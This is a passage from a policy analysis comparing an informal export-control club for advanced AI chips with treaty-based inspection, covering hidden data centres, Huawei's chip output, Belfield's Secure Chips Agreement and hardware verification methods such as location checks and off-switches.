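An export-control club could help a lot with tracking new chips, but it can't do the other two jobs. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Company records don't fill the gap, as the research group Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. It attributed about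 1.1 million of the rest to China, and the others belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

A rough calculation shows how much somebody could do below the satellite limit. On paper an H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. If 10,000 of them ran at a third of that speed for 35 days, they would perform

10,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 3) × 35 × 86,400 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about as much computing as OpenAI used to train GPT-4. In 25 weeks the same chips would reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the Biden administration wanted companies to report training runs. Developers also need less computing each year to train a model with a given ability, so governments worried about a particular ability would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller buildings.

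### Chips compared with centrifuges and missiles

Even for denial alone, a club that suits nuclear goods might not suit chips. Six differences matter most.

| | Centrifuges | Missiles | AI chips and chipmaking machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | 6 to 59 makers of each dual-use item on the nuclear list | Several, some of them outside the regime | One to three firms at many steps |
| Home-made substitute | A 1960s design can make bomb material | A Scud-type missile can hit a neighbour | Works, but far behind the leaders |
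| Ageing | Slow | Slow | A few years |
| Hiding | Secret plants are very hard to find | Flight tests are visible | Large data centres are visible, loose chips are not |
| Use without owning | Enriched uranium arrives as a shipment | Hardly possible | Easy to rent over the internet |
| Trade at stake | Small | Arms contracts | Probably over $200 billion a year |

The small number of suppliers favours an informal arrangement. ASML has a monopoly in lithography, TSMC makes almost all the most advanced logic chips, and only three firms make high-bandwidth memory. The supplier counts in the table come from *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Two or three governments can agree by telephone to refuse a sale. Inspectors would add little for a government that can already stop the sale, though such a concentrated industry would be easy to inspect. When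 there are more suppliers, it matters more that governments quickly tell each other about refusals. According to CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, when China began a domestic chip project in the 1990s, Japanese, Dutch and German firms sold it sensitive equipment while American officials were still discussing their own companies' applications.

China's own chips are the obvious threat to this arrangement, and output is growing fast from a low base. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia will make 5.9 million much more powerful chips in 2026. Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei's is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

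Huawei also depends on foreign parts for some of that growth. Epoch estimates that about 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips use stockpiled or smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, probably Chinese. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of usable memory that year, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

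Market shares inside China show a larger shift, but they reflect policy more than the quality of the substitutes, because Beijing has told its technology companies to stop buying some Nvidia chips. Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI processors and Nvidia's share fell below 60 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reports that Huawei and Cambricon are set to dominate the country's AI server market.

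For now, American licensing matters more to China's total computing power than Huawei's factories do. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. If that is right, the suppliers can still deny China the largest quantities of chips without any new institution, provided they want to. But Huawei is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to the Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). A government that allied suppliers turned down might settle for Huawei's chips, and a club without China could not prevent that.

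Chips become outdated much faster than centrifuges, which also helps the suppliers. The H100 first shipped in 2022. By January 2026 it brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity the world adds doubles every nine months. At that rate, a hoard of chips equal to 10 per cent of a year's new capacity would equal only about 0.6 per cent three years later, after four doublings.

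Chips age quickly, so a control list for them needs changing every year or so. This also favours informal lists, because treaty lists like the Chemical Weapons Convention's change slowly. But old chips still work, and a group that wants a model good enough to write malware doesn't have to keep up with the leading laboratories. A stockpile of old chips that is useless for competing with them could still be dangerous.

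Chips are easy to hide and resell, so controlling them requires stricter measures than an informal club provides. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that border guards can detect nuclear material because it is radioactive, but chips give off no such signal. A dealer can buy a few hundred chips legally and resell them. A denial notification helps only if an official has already recognized that the dealer's story is false. Tracing the chips requires ownership records and someone to check them.

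Renting chips raises a problem that the nuclear clubs hardly face. Countries do pay others to enrich uranium, but the product comes back as a physical shipment that IAEA inspectors can count, while a company that rents chips abroad gets back a file. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department clarified how its licensing rules apply to advanced chips bound for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, according to Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*. That covers chips these companies buy, but to find out who is renting chips, governments need cloud companies to identify their customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without customer identification, the United States cannot know how China is using the computing power it gets.

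A customer can also split a large job among several cloud companies, as money launderers split deposits among banks. Ansari relays a suggestion to copy the Financial Action Task Force, through which governments coordinate rules against money laundering. Its members accept common standards and review each other's compliance without a treaty. This is stricter than any export-control club, since no club reviews how its members handle licences, but much less strict than international inspections.

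The money involved puts more strain on chip controls than on any controls the clubs have run. Toshiba Machine broke CoCom's rules for $17.4 million. Nvidia's B300 costs roughly $40,000, and if Nvidia's 5.9 million chips sold for close to that on average, they would bring in more than $200 billion.

In the two-supplier example, neither country would want a club or sign a treaty if the contract were large enough. If the contract is worth 20 and the harm is still 7, two countries that share the sale each get 10 − 7 = 3, compared with 0 if both refuse.

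Now suppose that the United States puts the harm at 15 and the Netherlands still puts it at 7. If both sell, the United States gets −5 and the Netherlands gets 3. If both refuse, each gets 0, so the Netherlands would not agree to refuse without a payment. If the United States pays it 4, the United States gets −4 and the Netherlands gets 4, and both are better off than if both sell. They would still be tempted to cheat and would still need to know about each other's sales.

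Park similarly argues that Washington must acknowledge and offset the uneven costs that the real controls impose on its allies. This compensation could be investment, access to chips or research contracts, and it needs no inspectors.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's proposal aims to get countries to limit AI training by denying them chips. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty's rule for nuclear exports, the countries that make advanced chips would refuse to export large quantities to any country that an international AI agency had not certified. To be certified, a country would have to regulate the training of the most powerful models and let the agency verify this. A country could resume large purchases once it met the standard.

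Belfield expects this to take years and describes four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and sellers report every transfer to a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
2. Sellers keep a record of who is responsible for each chip, and auditors check a random sample.
3. New chips carry security features, such as a way to confirm their location.
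4. The suppliers withhold chips from countries outside the AI agency.

Random audits can detect large-scale smuggling by checking only a small share of chips. If a registry lists a million chips and smugglers have taken 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent, an audit of 300 chips picked at random has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, chance of finding at least one missing. If smugglers have taken only 1,000, the chance drops to about 26 per cent. Audits of this size are therefore good at detecting diversion large enough to supply a large training run, but poor at detecting smaller amounts. They also cannot detect chips that never entered the registry, including those that Huawei makes.

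The proposal would affect few goods, since Belfield estimates that the most advanced AI chips are fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips. Belfield concedes that controls encourage smuggling and domestic production, and that countries without the chips may resent the agreement as they resented the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might object to having to earn their supply. China would probably not join the AI agency at first, but Belfield argues that the agreement would at least offer it a way to get chips again, which the controls of the time did not.

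A more serious weakness is that the agreement could do little to constrain the United States. Its penalty is to withhold chips, and American companies design most of them. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in theory withhold machines and manufacturing from the United States, but they depend on it for their defence. Belfield also assumed, in 2024, that American chip controls had enough bipartisan support to last for the foreseeable future. Since then Washington has dropped one worldwide rule and agreed to allow H200 sales to China in return for a share of the revenue. Few governments would accept inspection in return for chips if a rival could get them by paying a fee.

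### The appeal to the Nuclear Suppliers Group

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". They cite the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group as precedents, and describe a system in which officials track shipments, measure quantities before and after transit, and share information about suspicious activity. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no staff to take such measurements and leaves them to national authorities and the IAEA. Treating chips like uranium would therefore require creating inspectors as well as a suppliers' club.

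Their aim is narrower than that of the current American controls. They want to keep chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states, and they leave the rivalry between the United States and China to deterrence. This makes the nuclear precedent more useful, because the kind of shared interest that kept Washington and Moscow cooperating in the Nuclear Suppliers Group might also bring China into a chip club directed at terrorists. China would never join a club directed at itself, though, and it would be hard to persuade Beijing that a club that tracked where its chips went had a different target.

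Terrorists also need far fewer chips than a government does. A club that let 1 per cent of chips leak could keep China well behind while letting a small group get all the chips it wanted. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also want AI companies to protect their models from theft and misuse, since a group that can steal a trained model doesn't need the chips to train one.

### What chips could report about themselves

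Chips might be able to do some of the checks that inspectors would otherwise do. Ansari reviews 20 proposed methods and rates how close each is to use. The ratings are one researcher's judgment based on published work, so they may miss progress that companies have kept secret. The table lists the main examples.

| Readiness | Methods |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records, electricity monitoring, customs data, visits by inspectors |
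| Needs engineering only | Software that checks a chip's location, a chip registry, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research | Meters that count a chip's operations, proof of how a developer trained a model, built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only if several governments approve |

In the location check, a trusted server sends the chip a puzzle that only that chip can answer and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives in 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server. A chip sold to Singapore and smuggled to Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least about 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. Its owner could make the chip look further away by delaying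 the reply, but could not make it look nearer without extracting its secret key. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years.

Off-switches are further from use. In one design, thousands of small circuits spread across a chip each need a regularly renewed digital licence, and the chip stops working if the licences lapse. Ten thousand such circuits, with 40,000 transistors each, would use half a per cent of an H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough once engineers add protection against tampering. Nobody has yet shown that such a switch would survive in the hands of a hostile government, and many countries would refuse to depend on chips that the US government could turn off.

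Most of the methods that help suppliers refuse sales are nearly ready. With a location check, the United States can learn that a chip has left Singapore and stop supplying the dealer. Companies could use such checks to comply with the Chip Security Act if it becomes law.

Limits that apply to everyone depend on methods that still need research. Of Ansari's core requirements for a treaty, only inspections and supply-chain controls are close to ready. The others are operation meters, proof of training, secure processors that keep a verifiable record, and off-switches. An inspector today could count the chips in a building but could not reliably tell whether they had been training a banned model. Koopmanschap and Barten's crude solution is to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot monitor and check that they stay off. A complete halt is thus easier to verify than a limit, though far fewer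 governments would agree to one.

Time is also short. Ansari cites estimates that the missing features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips have them. Work that began at the start of 2027 would finish between the middle of 2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari expects chipmaking to stay concentrated enough for a few governments to insist on such features until sometime between 2032 and 2036. These dates are guesses, but if governments wait for the hardware before agreeing on a treaty, they could easily be too late to require it.

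### The case for a light club

A club of chip suppliers could start much sooner than a treaty with inspectors. Its members would follow the Nuclear Suppliers Group's procedure for chips and chipmaking machines, using a shared control list, prompt denial notifications and a no-undercut rule.

In 2022 CSIS proposed a coalition wider than Wassenaar that would share information, give advance notice of exports and coordinate enforcement. It would include Taiwan, Singapore and Israel, and Russia would have no veto. Governments have already done some of this without a treaty. After Russia invaded Ukraine, 39 countries aligned their export controls on Russia, and in 2023 the G7 set up a group to exchange information on violations.

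The members could add stricter features one at a time. They could require large buyers to accept audits as a condition of sale, much as nuclear suppliers require safeguards. The auditors could work for the suppliers at first, since no agency like the IAEA exists for chips. Peer review of licensing, like the Financial Action Task Force's reviews of money-laundering controls, would address the complaint that allies apply the same rules differently. Majority voting on changes to the list would prevent a single member from blocking them, as can happen in Wassenaar, though the Netherlands would be unlikely to let other countries vote on what ASML may sell.

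Calcara and Meyers (2026), in *Transatlantic Cooperation on AI and National Security*, also see promise in a future "club" of the EU, the United States and similar democracies, but think a grand agreement is out of reach for now. European countries disagree about China, and Washington gives little weight to its allies' interests. American policy is also unpredictable, because officials use chip controls for security, for industrial advantage and as something to trade in negotiations. Calcara and Meyers suggest starting with regular talks, joint risk assessments and cooperation on older kinds of chip, where European and American interests are closer.

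A treaty would make American reversals more awkward but would not prevent them, just as the treaty on intermediate-range missiles did not stop the United States from withdrawing. American unpredictability would also make a treaty harder to negotiate. If Congress enacts the MATCH Act's penalties, they might produce the common list without the trust that makes governments share information about their own companies.

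An informal club could not stop China from building AI with chips it makes, already has or rents. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI. A better club would not address the concerns of people who accept that argument and think such systems are dangerous no matter who builds them, including Americans.

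### Evidence that would favour each side

Huawei's output in 2027 will be an early test of whether chip controls need a treaty. If Epoch is right that the stockpile of foreign memory is running out, Huawei's output of its better chips should depend on what Chinese memory makers can supply. If that happens, loosely coordinated suppliers will have denied China an important component without a treaty. If Huawei keeps finding hundreds of thousands of sets of foreign memory, the suppliers need better records and audits, and perhaps inspectors at the warehouses of large buyers.

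Court cases could show which kind of failure is more common. If dealers who were refused chips in one country bought them in another, denial notifications would prevent that. If dealers instead got licences at the first attempt with convincing papers, sharing refusals would do little, and someone would have to visit the buildings where the chips are supposed to be.

The case for an informal club would also be stronger if the Netherlands or Japan restricted the servicing of chipmaking machines in China in return for American investment or market access. It would be weaker if they did so only under threat and their companies then began redesigning their machines to avoid American parts.

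Large exports of Huawei chips would weaken the case for any club that leaves China out. A few thousand chips sent to Egypt would hardly matter, but several hundred thousand a year would give buyers the club had refused another source. Suppliers in the club would then have to bargain with Beijing to keep chips from terrorists or unstable governments.

The most useful evidence about limits that apply to everyone would come from trials. American and Chinese officials could each let the other side inspect one data centre and try to work out what its chips had been used for. Engineers could give a hostile laboratory a few thousand chips with built-in meters and see whether it could falsify the readings undetected. If these trials succeeded, a treaty would be much more plausible, even if no government was ready to sign one.

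A more efficient training method could undo that. If developers learned to build the models that governments fear most with 1,000 chips instead of 100,000, the computers would fit in an ordinary office building, where inspectors would have little chance of finding them. A supplier's refusal to sell would not stop anyone who already owned 1,000 chips.
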